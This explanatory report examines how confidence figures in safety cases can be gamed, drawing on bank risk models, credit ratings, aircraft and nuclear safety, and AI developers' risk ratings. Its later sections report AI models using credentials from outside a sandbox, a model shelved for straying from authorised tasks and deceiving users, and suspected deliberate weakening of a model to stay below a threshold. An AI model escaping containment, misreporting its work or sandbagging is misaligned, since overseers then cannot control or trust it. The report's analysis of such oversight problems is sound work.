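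Poor models don't adequately explain why the risk estimates were too low overall. The models used to set capital predicted which borrowers would default better than the other models did, so a supervisor who tested only how well they ranked borrowers would have thought they were good. Simple optimism doesn't explain it well either, because a bank that believed these loans were safer would normally charge less for them, and the banks charged more.

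There is also little sign of crude manipulation, since estimates for existing loans did not fall significantly when the loans moved to the new system. The problem was mainly in new loans. In 2010, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated defaults by about one percentage point more than estimates for loans made in the year before. The models could use loan officers' impressions of a company's management as an input, and officers may have stopped passing on unfavourable ones.

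A more innocent possibility is that the bank with the most optimistic estimate tends to offer the best terms and win the loan, so its estimate is the one recorded. Behn and colleagues can't exclude this, though they think the interest rates show that banks knew about the risk. They suggest that the reform made the models less accurate by changing the banks' incentives, as in Goodhart's law, and do not allege fraud.

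Supervisors had to approve the models and banks had to validate them every year, yet the bias persisted throughout the five years studied, partly because supervisors examined one model at a time and did not see the interest rates. Suppose a bank has 500 loans with a reported default probability of 0.06% and a true one of 0.53%. It should expect two or three defaults a year, but in about one year in four it will have at most one, as it usually would if the reported figure were correct. Behn and colleagues could detect the bias because they had nearly 240,000 yearly observations.

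### Different banks rating the same loan

Large American loans often have several lenders. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used the risk estimates that 15 banks gave US regulators for 14,870 shared loans between 2010 and 2013. They compared each estimate with the median estimate from all the banks reporting on that loan in the same quarter. On average, one bank's estimates were 25% below the median and another's were 69% above it.

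Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. A capital ratio one percentage point lower was associated with an estimated default probability 0.07 percentage points lower, about a tenth of the typical estimate of 0.7%. The link was stronger for loans that made up more of a bank's portfolio, where a low estimate saves more capital, and for loans to private companies, where there is less public information to check the bank's estimate against. The link remained when Plosser and Santos compared each bank only with itself over time, so a permanently relaxed attitude to risk at some banks cannot explain it.

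These comparisons were between banks, not with actual defaults, so they could not show which estimates were right. Some of the banks were also still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet determine how much capital they had to hold. Honest disagreement can also produce different estimates. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, links differing estimates for the same loan to banks' credit models as well as to incentives and private information.

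### Trading losses and the penalty for underestimating them

Banks also calculate the risk of their trading. A bank's "value at risk" is usually the loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so an accurate model should average about 0.63 breaches (days with a larger loss) per quarter.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected 497 quarterly reports from 16 large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe. The banks averaged 0.54 breaches of their own risk figures per quarter, very close to the expected number. But the average was 0.09 in 2002–2006, 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 in 2010–2013. The banks overestimated their risk in calm years and greatly underestimated it during the financial crisis. A regulator who checked only the overall average would have concluded that the models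 worked.

The crisis explains some of this, but a bank's own finances also mattered. When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches the next quarter, after accounting for the bank's usual record and market conditions. Under simplifying assumptions, Begley and colleagues estimate that this corresponds to understating risk by about 20%.

A bank that misjudged the crisis might have lost capital while its model was failing, without any attempt to save capital. To distinguish misjudgement from such an attempt, Begley and colleagues used a step in the penalty for breaches. A bank can have up to four breaches in a year without consequences. From the fifth, it must show that its model is sound, and its capital requirement usually rises. A bank that already expects this has less to lose from another breach. Banks with four to eight breaches in the previous three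 quarters averaged 2.38 in the next quarter, while those with three or fewer averaged 0.28. However, the first group had only 24 observations, and a bank whose model is failing will tend to have more breaches anyway.

Other evidence on trading models is mixed. Sizova found that banks were slightly more likely to report switching to a model that raised their capital requirement, which is not what we would expect if they were simply gaming the requirement. But those models then performed worse. After a rule change meant to better capture US banks' trading risk, reported risk fell and underreporting increased.

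The penalty is still substantial. In 2025 JP Morgan had to hold billions of dollars more capital after a volatile quarter in which US banks had their most breaches since 2021, according to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m*.

### How risky loans became AAA securities

Credit ratings worked more like a confidence threshold than the bank rules did. Some investors could buy only highly rated securities, so a rating just below the required level could rule out a sale.

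*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains how sellers turned risky loans into securities with the top rating, AAA. In its example, two bonds each have a 10% chance of paying nothing and otherwise pay $1. The seller pools them and sells two claims, a junior one that takes the first dollar of losses and a senior one that loses money only if both bonds fail. The senior claim has a 1% chance of failing if the bonds fail independently and a 10% chance if they always fail together, as with two legs of a safety case that each leave 10% doubt.

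Sellers also pooled the middle-ranking claims from many such deals and divided them again. Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds each. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and defaults in the same pool had a correlation of 0.2. They then changed one assumption at a time. The table shows the resulting ratings, without pluses and minuses.

| Claim | Original assumptions | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.6 | Default probability 7.5% | Default probability 10% |
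|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior claim on one pool | AAA | A | BBB | AAA | A |
| Middle claim on one pool | BBB | BB | B | B | CCC |
| Middle claim on the repackaged claims | AAA | B | C | BBB | Below the scale |

The repackaged claim and the senior claim on a single pool both start at AAA, but an error in the correlation lowers the repackaged claim to B, well below investment grade. The initial rating does not reflect this greater sensitivity to error. Even these results assume that defaults in different pools are unrelated, which was unrealistic for mortgages that all depended on American house prices.

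Real securities have failed in the way the simulation shows. In 2007 Merrill Lynch underwrote 30 AAA-rated claims on pools of asset-backed securities, and 27 of them were later downgraded to "junk", meaning below investment grade. The simulation does not describe a particular market or anyone's motives.

### Ratings above the agency's own model

Bad assumptions were one problem, and another was that analysts departed from the model's results. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) examined 916 of these deals, known as collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). It found that a leading agency often gave an AAA rating to a larger share of a deal than its main model supported. Deals with larger upward adjustments were later downgraded more severely.

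In Griffin and Tang's 2009 draft, 84% of the adjustments were upward, and the average adjustment added 12.1 percentage points to the AAA share. In the fifth of deals with the worst model results, the model supported an AAA rating for 42.6% of the deal, and the agency gave that rating to 69.4%. The best fifth had almost no adjustment. The adjustments therefore hid much of the difference between weak and strong deals. Neither the manager's experience nor extra protection such as insurance explained the adjustments.

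The draft also describes how the people structuring the deals could use the agency's rating software for free. They often knew the probable result before they asked for a rating, and could change the deal if the result fell short. If they disagreed with the agency, they could pay a small fee to break the contract and try another agency. A developer who can run a regulator's confidence formula in private has a similar advantage.

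Competition seems to be partly why the analysts made the adjustments. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that agencies adjusted their ratings upwards when a competitor used more lenient assumptions. AAA claims rated by both Moody's and S&P also defaulted more often than those rated by only one of the two, so a second favourable rating did not indicate a safer security, even though it looked like independent support.

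### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006 a fire on a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft over Afghanistan killed all 14 people on board. The aircraft had just refuelled in mid-air, and fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct. Its safety case, completed the previous year, should have identified the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case was full of errors and missed the key dangers.

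BAE Systems, the company that prepared most of the case, had to list the hazards and rate how severe and how likely each one was. The two ratings determined its risk class, and the engineers could close a hazard once they had evidence that it was under control. In 2004 the company presented its work as complete, although about 40% of the hazards were still open and about 30% had no classification. The review concluded that the company deliberately did not tell the Ministry of Defence how much was unfinished.

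The ministry's project team then classified the remaining hazards itself. It rated the fire risk from the hot duct "tolerable". The review called the basis for that rating inadequate and unrealistic. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, endorsed BAE's work without reading BAE's reports.

The safety case also described fuel leaks in that part of the aircraft as improbable, meaning they would affect only one or two aircraft in the life of the fleet. The air force's Board of Inquiry found about 40 fuel leaks a year across the fleet between 2000 and 2005. Anyone who compared the label with the maintenance records would have had good reason to question it.

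This is not a clear case of people optimising a figure. Withholding the number of open hazards was deceptive, according to the review, but there is no sign that anyone adjusted likelihoods to make the case meet a threshold. The review put more weight on a widespread belief that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway, which turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise. The project team also wanted to finish. Rating the hazard "Tolerable" allowed the team to close it, and nobody with the authority to object checked the reasons for the rating.

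### The Challenger estimates

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The working engineers gave the higher estimates, and management gave the lowest. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one.

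Estimates for the main engines differed almost as much. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre put the chance of failure at about 1 in 300, while the managers they reported to put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman also noted that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rocket flights had failed, about 1 in 24. He accepted that a mature design built with great care might do better, perhaps 1 in 100, but saw no basis for 1 in 100,000. NASA lost two of the shuttle's 135 missions.

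Some of the reasoning behind the official confidence was weak. NASA argued in one document that because the shuttle carried people, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". After an earlier flight, engineers found that hot gas had burned a third of the way through a rubber seal in a booster rocket. Because a seal in a test had failed only when cut three times as deep, officials described this as a safety factor of three. But the design did not allow for any burning, so the damage meant something was wrong.

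Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure, without claiming to know which was true. The managers might have wanted to reassure the government and protect NASA's funding, or they might have sincerely believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. The figure came mainly from judgement rather than detailed calculation, so Challenger is weak evidence about gaming a formula. It is better evidence that an organisation can rely on a figure about 1,000 times more favourable than its own engineers would support.

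### Targets that improved designs

Numerical targets have also made systems safer. When British engineers developed automatic landing for fog, the aviation regulator asked for no more than about one fatal accident in 10 million landings, roughly ten times better than pilots achieved. A single autopilot could not meet that target, and rewriting the argument for it would not have been enough. The Trident airliner therefore had three autopilots, so that if one failed, the other two could override it.

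Regulators derived the one-in-a-billion target for modern airliners from accident records. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these. Regulators divided that tenth among an assumed 100 possible catastrophic failures, which allowed each one to occur at most once per billion flight hours.

Besides calculating a risk figure, aircraft designers must make sure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely they think that failure is. For software, the main standards rely on the assurance levels described earlier and do not accept a calculated failure probability. The Airbus A320 has two types of flight control computer, with different processors and separately written software, to make them less likely to share the same mistakes.

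This approach still depends on people classifying hazards correctly. In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that Boeing had rated unwanted activation of a new flight control function on the 737 MAX as "major", well below "catastrophic", because it assumed pilots would respond quickly and correctly. The rules allow major failures to happen much more often than catastrophic ones. The function, which relied on a single sensor at a time, contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

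In nuclear power, the best-documented benefit of calculating risk comes from the analysis behind the figure. The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), sponsored by the US nuclear regulator, estimated the risk from many sequences of failures. Engineers had concentrated on the rupture of a large pipe, but the study found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. Four years later, a stuck valve and confused control-room staff led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The regulator then made more use of such analyses, and in 1988 it asked every American plant to search for its own weak points. Most operators reported improvements to equipment or procedures.

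The overall figures deserve less trust. The US regulator's benchmark is no more than one case of core damage in 10,000 years of operating a reactor. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for a combined 14,500 years or so, and five had melted down (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima), which is about one meltdown every 2,900 years. The comparison is rough, because the three at Fukushima shared one cause and Chernobyl's design was very different from that of American reactors. But a calculation can badly underestimate a hazard. Fukushima's owner had planned for a tsunami of about six metres, and the one that hit the plant was more than twice as high.

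Aviation and nuclear power also improved through accident investigations, better training and stricter inspections. Nobody has run an experiment that isolates the effect of the targets. The automatic landing system is the clearest example here of a target that changed a design, but one example does not show how often this happens.

### What carries over to safety cases

The strongest lesson from banking is that figures can become biased even when specialists approve the method and nobody commits fraud. The banks used their discretion over inputs that supervisors could not easily check. A safety case leaves at least as much discretion, for example in the confidence assigned to a leaf claim or to the independence of two legs of the argument. Approving the rule for propagating confidence in advance would not remove that discretion.

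The banking data does not show how much developers would understate doubt in a safety case. If they understated it by the 22–29% found for the same German companies, a reported confidence of 99% should be about 98.6–98.7%. If they understated it as much as banks did for their supposedly safest loans, it should be about 91%.

The incentives also differ. A German bank gained a little from every reduction in its risk estimates, while a developer facing a single threshold gains nothing until the case passes. Credit ratings are a closer match in that respect, because sellers designed securities to reach a particular rating. A developer may also fear an accident more than a bank fears one bad loan. That fear would discourage developers from deliberately inflating their confidence figures, but it would do less to prevent sincere, mistaken confidence like the belief that the Nimrod was safe.

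Another difference, which makes safety cases more worrying, is that the confidence figure for a single system has no record comparable to the banks'. Banks had thousands of loans, and a trading model could fail its test within months, yet establishing the bias still took years and detailed records.

The aviation targets worked under conditions that many safety cases lack. Engineers could measure how often components failed, airlines reported problems from a very large number of flights, and some design rules applied regardless of the calculated risk. A regulator can impose such rules on a new kind of system from the start, but failure records take years to build up. Until then, a high confidence figure rests mostly on judgement, as the managers' estimate for the shuttle did.

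## Where confidence figures enter approval decisions today

Few engineers seem to calculate a confidence figure for a real safety case, and fewer still need one for approval. Leading AI developers rate the risk from their models in words such as "low". The pressure to optimise confidence figures is therefore weak for now, although some people have reasons to want a number and a threshold.

### What safety engineers use

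Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people with an average of 16 years' experience working on assurance cases for real systems. Nine had experience with cars, and others had worked on cases for defence, railways, nuclear power or medical devices.

| Answer | People (out of 19) |
|---|---|
| Had used peer or independent review | 19 |
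| Had used defeaters | 12 |
| Had used checklists | 9 |
| Had used a quantitative method on a real system | 2 |
| Had a negative opinion of quantitative methods | 13 |
| Had used confidence assessments of any kind in deployment decisions | 6 |

The last row includes reviews and checklists, so at most two of these people could have used a calculated figure to help decide on deployment. The researchers recruited through their own professional contacts, and 13 of the 19 people were in North America, so the numbers are only a rough guide to the profession.

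Participants distrusted the numbers partly because nobody had shown that the methods work. Some said that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", since people who rely on calculations elsewhere in engineering might trust it. One imagined telling a regulator that the team was 86% confident its system would not harm anyone, and then having to prove the 86%.

Ten participants found the results hard to interpret. Diemert and colleagues ask whether 0.82 would be enough to deploy a system, or 0.87. A threshold set by a regulator would settle both questions, so it might appeal even to engineers who distrust the figures. There is also some demand for a standard method. Sixteen participants thought confidence assessment should be mandatory or recommended, and many who stopped short of "mandatory" did so because no method except review is widely recognised.

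Engineers can game non-numerical methods too. Diemert and colleagues note that an engineer can often reword an ordinary claim as a defeater, and that a case full of such defeaters may look stronger than it is. One published measure is the number of defeaters resolved out of the total. Adding ten trivial defeaters and resolving them all would turn "8 out of 10" into "18 out of 20".

### A company that wrote every case twice

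Between 2010 and 2016, the software company BlackBerry QNX calculated probabilities but did not show them to its external auditors. Hobbs (2019), in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, explains that the company prepared two versions of each argument for its operating system. The auditors received one in Goal Structuring Notation, without numbers, because they expected that format. The company's own safety engineers received a Bayesian network.

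For the 2018 certification, the company asked its engineers to argue that the product was unsafe. This uncovered more than 20 problems that the earlier cases had missed, and the company had to send the certifier 13 requests for time to fix problems. For example, programmers had always confirmed that they published the results of an automatic code check with every change. When someone asked whether they could think of an exception, some said people did not always publish new results after revising code during a review.

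Hobbs found no intent to mislead in the earlier cases. The Bayesian networks had not revealed these problems even though external approval did not depend on the networks, so a figure can be uninformative without anyone trying to inflate it. But this is one vendor's account of its own product, and a second review by any method might have found problems. The company stopped preparing a separate Bayesian network, though it kept exploring ways to add numbers to the new kind of argument. Hobbs also warns about false precision, since inputs like "about 60%" can produce an output of 78.73662772635%.

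### Accepting a claim once the figure is high enough

Researchers have proposed a more formal role for the figure. *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases* (Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina, 2021) describes the idea behind many existing methods, which is that people can consider a claim true once the calculated belief in it passes a preset threshold.

Treating a claim as true once it meets a threshold discards the remaining doubt. If a top claim needs seven independent subclaims and each just meets a 95% threshold, the chance that all seven are true is about 70%. Nešić and colleagues instead calculate a lower limit for belief in the conclusion, counting no support from cases where a premise is false. They tried their method on the altered arguments that Graydon and Holloway had used against earlier methods, and report that it gave sensible results. The results still depend on the probabilities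 that people enter.

A threshold for the whole argument puts pressure on every part of it. The seven-part fragment that Barrett and colleagues examined needs about 99.3% confidence in each component to reach 95%, and both of the older rules in Assurance 2.0 give nearly the same value:

- With the product rule, each component needs the seventh root of 0.95, which is 99.27%.
- With the sum of doubts, the seven components share a total doubt of 5%, so each can have only 0.71%.

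Barrett and colleagues expect such values to be very hard to justify, especially for claims about uncertain future events, and a full safety case to be harder still. With 110 components, each would need 99.95% confidence under the product rule.

Teams may be tempted to round their confidence estimates up. Suppose a safety case has seven components and the team's honest confidence in each is 97%, which gives 81% overall. Raising each estimate by 2.3 percentage points brings the overall figure to 95%. Each change is small, and nobody has the data to show that 97% is right and 99.3% is wrong. If seven specialists each round up a little, the case can pass without any of them feeling responsible for the result.

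The 99.3% applies only if the claim needs all seven components and they are independent. Barrett and colleagues suggest the target might be easier to reach if several separate arguments supported the same claim, or if the claim itself included a probability. Both can be good practice, but they can also be used to inflate the confidence figure.

### How AI developers rate their own models

Barrett and colleagues knew of no standard guidelines for assessing confidence in frontier AI, so developers choose their own methods. The AI company Anthropic publishes regular reports on catastrophic risk from its models. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides its argument about misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) into eight claims, some with subclaims. This structure is close to that of a safety case, but the report expresses confidence in words where Assurance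 2.0 would use probabilities. For example, it describes severe, pervasive, unnoticed misalignment as "very unlikely" and catastrophic harm from it as "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

Readers can interpret these words very differently. In an invented example, one reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely" to mean 75%, which leaves a 0.25% chance of unmitigated misalignment. Another might take them to mean 10% and 55%, which leaves a 4.5% chance, 18 times as high. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish an overall probability that its safety argument is correct.

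The table shows how Anthropic has rated the risk from misaligned models since 2025, under slightly different names.

| When | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Claude Opus 4 | "Very low, but not completely negligible" |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | "Very low" |
| August 2026 | Models covered by the risk report | "Low" |
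| November 2026 | Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | "Low" |

In April the rating stayed at "very low", although Anthropic thought the risk had risen. In June, Anthropic corrected a summary that said "low" to match the "very low" in the body of the document. A reader could not have worked out from the argument which rating was right, because there was no calculation to repeat. The rating later changed to "low", which Anthropic attributes to greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests.

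Individual test results do not determine the rating either. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an environment meant to contain the model). Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, yet Mythos 5.2 has the worse rating. This may be reasonable, since the rating also depends on a model's abilities and on how well its developers understand it, but it shows that assigning a rating takes a lot of judgement.

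That judgement can also rest on a false assumption. Anthropic has filters that should stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. In August it disclosed that some traffic had bypassed them for eleven months, including 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It then changed its February rating for the relevant risk from "very low" to "low". A numerical probability would have been just as wrong, because everyone involved thought the filters were on.

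OpenAI uses verbal levels to describe what its models can do. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which led the company to strengthen its protections. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the limitations section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

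Later in September, OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, though the Free Press Journal could not identify which ones (*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

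The decision shows that a developer can stop a release for safety reasons without a confidence figure, even at a commercial cost. But outsiders don't know exactly what standard OpenAI used, so they can't check whether it applies that standard consistently. A published number would make this easier to check, but would also give the company's teams a target to optimise for. Even without a number, good results on the same two evaluations will be weaker evidence of safety if OpenAI trains later models to do well on them.

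### Whether a developer can aim at a word

A word is in some ways harder to optimise for than a number. Software can recalculate a confidence figure for thousands of drafts, while a person has to judge whether a risk is "low", though a language model could do that too. Small changes to the argument usually don't change the word, so there is less reason to make them. Anthropic also continued to release models after its rating changed to "low", so a developer may not lose much by admitting to a higher risk.

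Anthropic's record also gives little sign of a company determined to protect its ratings, since it raised one itself and revised another retrospectively. Outside reviewers can object to a verbal rating as well. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's argument did not adequately support its February conclusion that the risk from automated research and development was "very low". This does not necessarily mean that the risk was higher.

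However, a verbal rating can hide a gradual decline in confidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, notes that Anthropic treated some subclaims about Mythos 5.2 as weaker than before but kept its conclusions because it thought they had more support than they needed. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with the "low" rating, but worries that a developer who assesses each model as a small change from the last can dismiss every change in turn. If ten releases each took one point off a confidence figure of 98%, people would notice the fall to 88%, but a rating could stay at "low" throughout.

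Mowshowitz also describes Anthropic's risk ratings as ultimately "a function of vibes", though he accepts that most of the resulting decisions are good. He asks what results would have changed them. A developer that has not said in advance where "low" ends can set that limit after seeing the evidence, which makes a verbal rating easier to defend than a figure that has to reach 95%.

One of Anthropic's thresholds is whether AI has doubled the pace of the company's AI research and development. The sharpest dispute over Mythos 5.2 was about Anthropic's judgment that the model had not reached it. Mowshowitz objects that the estimated speed-up was 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and that 32 of 100 versions of the statistical analysis gave at least 2. Taken at face value, the 100 versions support only about 68% confidence that the speed-up was below the threshold. Anthropic had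 other evidence, so 68% is not necessarily the right figure, but stating a confidence figure would have shown how close the decision was.

The day after the release, Anthropic disclosed in a financial filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Mowshowitz thinks it plausible that the company deliberately weakened Mythos 5.2 to stay below 2. The only evidence offered is that an earlier version was better at AI research. If the company did weaken the model, it changed the system itself, which rewriting an argument would not do. A developer that sets its own thresholds can also change them. Anthropic's August report lists updates to two thresholds, which may have been improvements.

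### Safety cases written just before release

Feakins and colleagues think safety cases for frontier AI often start too late. Many proposals concern only the decision to deploy, so the developer argues that a finished model is safe because tests have not found serious problems. In aviation, by contrast, engineers make design decisions throughout development to reduce danger, and tests are only one part of the argument. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to do the same, for example by changing how they train a model if they worry it could help someone make weapons.

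Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the tests in this work are rigorous and that its authors don't intend to produce paperwork for its own sake. Some of those authors also discuss earlier stages of development, but Feakins and colleagues find the discussion too brief.

A confidence threshold would be riskier if the safety case were written late. Retraining a finished model that has a launch date is slow and expensive, so this is when a team is most tempted to rewrite the argument instead. A team that calculated the figure a year earlier could still change the model.

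### What the law requires

Four sets of rules cover the largest AI developers in their jurisdictions, and none appears to require a confidence figure.

| Rules | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
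| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028 |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can choose to sign | Set levels of acceptable risk in advance, estimate the risks and justify releasing the model |

The EU code comes closest to requiring a confidence figure, because companies that sign it must compare their risk estimates with the levels they have set and allow a safety margin. But they can express the estimates in words instead of numbers, and an estimate of risk is different from confidence in the argument behind it.

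California also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The prohibition could discourage deliberate exaggeration, but it might also discourage precise figures, since a lawyer would probably find "low" easier to defend than "99%".

The Illinois audits could make confidence figures a target, even if no law mentions them, if auditors begin to ask for them. Auditors will need some way to decide whether a company's safety work is adequate, and a number is convenient to check.

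### Grading the audit

Another approach is to report how thoroughly someone checked the developer's claims. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Their dates for the levels are estimates from January 2026, and those for the upper two assume significant investment.

| Level | What auditors would do | When it could be ready |
|---|---|---|
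| AAL-1, limited | Test one system for a few weeks, with some non-public information | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Spend months reproducing some of the company's tests, reading its safety cases and interviewing staff | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Monitor the company for years, with full access to its models and authority to examine anything | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Check continuously for deliberate deception, including through surprise inspections and hardware checks | Possibly late 2027 |

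Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

An assurance level differs from a confidence figure because it describes how well supported the auditor's conclusion is, even if that conclusion is unfavourable. An AAL-3 audit could find, with high assurance, that a company's safeguards are very poor. A developer also cannot move from AAL-1 to AAL-2 by rewriting its argument, because AAL-2 requires auditors to have more access and do more work.

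But a company could still choose the lowest level that lets it advertise an audit. At AAL-1, auditors would take most of the company's statements at face value and could not detect deliberate concealment. At AAL-2, they would verify most or all of the safety case and should be able to catch a company that reports only its favourable test results. Any probabilities in the case would then need support the auditors could examine, although for many leaf claims that support would still be only someone's judgement.

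## AI systems that draft and score safety cases

Language models can already draft safety cases and grade them. If they become good at both, calculating a confidence figure will take little effort, and a developer could produce a thousand drafts as easily as one. No one has directly tested whether an AI system would inflate the figure. The evidence that it would comes from a simple derivation and from experiments on other tasks, such as answering medical questions and writing code.

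### What the drafting tools do

The earliest tools fill in templates. Engineers have long reused argument patterns from successful cases, leaving blanks for the system's name, hazards and evidence, and researchers have had models such as GPT-4o fill in those blanks. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering. Fourteen of them concerned assurance cases or defeaters, and nine of those relied mainly on prompting, without substantial access to outside documents. A model used this way can write a plausible argument about the depot's valve without having seen any trial results.

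Newer tools search for the evidence themselves. Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, built one for a small company that must show that its wildfire monitoring system meets the cybersecurity requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The tool starts with one requirement and a short description of the product. It then searches the company's design documents and test reports, refines its searches based on what it finds, and writes a tree of claims, arguments and evidence. Each item of evidence has a place for a confidence score.

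The tool wrote 70 cases containing 356 items of evidence, 307 of which (86%) cited a source. Ikhwantri and colleagues stress that this percentage measures traceability, not whether the evidence is correct. The 49 items without a source may reveal gaps in the company's documentation. If the company made the percentage a target, the tool could attach a loosely related document to each of the 49, which would raise the score to 100% and hide any gaps.

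Ikhwantri and colleagues also found a limit to redrafting. The tool could supply the clearer arguments or extra detail that initial drafts often needed, but to comply with a higher security level, the company would have to change its practices and update the evidence.

### How well models grade a case

*LLMs as Judges* tested four language models as reviewers of four published assurance cases, including ones for a drug infusion pump and part of a self-driving system. The models applied four criteria, such as whether the evidence relates to the claims and whether the argument survives criticism. Three styles of prompt and five repetitions produced 960 reviews, each with a score from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). The table averages the published scores over the four criteria.

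| Model | Plain prompt | Step-by-step instructions | Instructions and a worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.61 | 3.25 | 3.09 |
| GPT-4o | 2.79 | 3.08 | 3.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.09 | 3.39 | 2.96 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.59 | 3.42 | 3.54 |

The same four cases scored from 2.6 to 3.6, depending on the model and the prompt. A developer who could choose the grader and wanted the highest score would choose GPT-4.1 with the plain prompt. The models also disagreed about individual cases. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, their agreement ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, and it was below zero for nine of the 12 combinations of criterion and prompt.

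All four models found some unsupported claims but missed others, and all sometimes made things up. In the infusion pump case, two claims had the same label by mistake, and Gemini reported that both lacked evidence when only one did. The models also criticised cases for relying on documents that the researchers hadn't given them. *LLMs as Judges* concludes that human reviewers are still necessary. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do much better, but better models won't fix the study's method, which had no answer key and relied on one person to rate the quality of all 960 reviews.

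A grader can also reward text for sounding right. In part of the wildfire study, the company's product owner, a co-author, rated two small models' explanations of why evidence did or didn't support a claim. One model's explanations averaged about 3 out of 5 and the other's about 2. A larger language model gave both about 3.2. Ikhwantri and colleagues call this "plausibility bias". This bias would matter a great deal in a safety case, because a language model can very easily make any argument sound plausible.

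### The NASA critique

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) looked for scientific support for these tools. They found 14 works, eight of which described a test of whether the tool worked.

In some tests, researchers quizzed a model about the notation for safety arguments, but the answers are in manuals available online. Other tests checked whether a model could reproduce what people had written. In one, a model looked for defeaters to 58 statements in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider and fully matched more than half of those that people had identified. Graydon and Lehman object that the examples were older than the models, which might have seen them in training. The examples were also small, came from academic papers, and left out much of what a real safety case needs. Graydon and Lehman found no evidence that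 the tools' abilities extended to full safety arguments.

Graydon and Lehman also describe language models as repeating patterns without regard for truth, which fits the models of late 2026 less well than those of early 2025. Their other main objection, which doesn't depend on how good the models are, is that thinking about the system is the hard part of writing a safety case, and checking a machine's argument is a different task from constructing one. Nobody knows how well people check such arguments, and a fluent draft may tempt them to think less. Graydon and Lehman want experiments on the people who use these tools, and comparisons with cheaper help such as checklists of common defeaters.

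In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?* (2025), Robin Bloomfield, one of the developers of Assurance 2.0, similarly asks whether people produce good cases despite their struggle to write them or because of it. If engineers notice the bypass pipe because of that struggle, a tool that removes it could improve the document while making the depot less safe. Bloomfield nonetheless expects that engineers, who now have to justify using AI for this work, will one day have to justify not using it.

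### What automation could improve

These tools are appealing partly because safety cases can be very long. The safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, according to *LLMs as Judges*. Reviewers may check the presentation of such a long document and never get to the argument. A language model can compare every claim with every document and repeat the comparison the next day.

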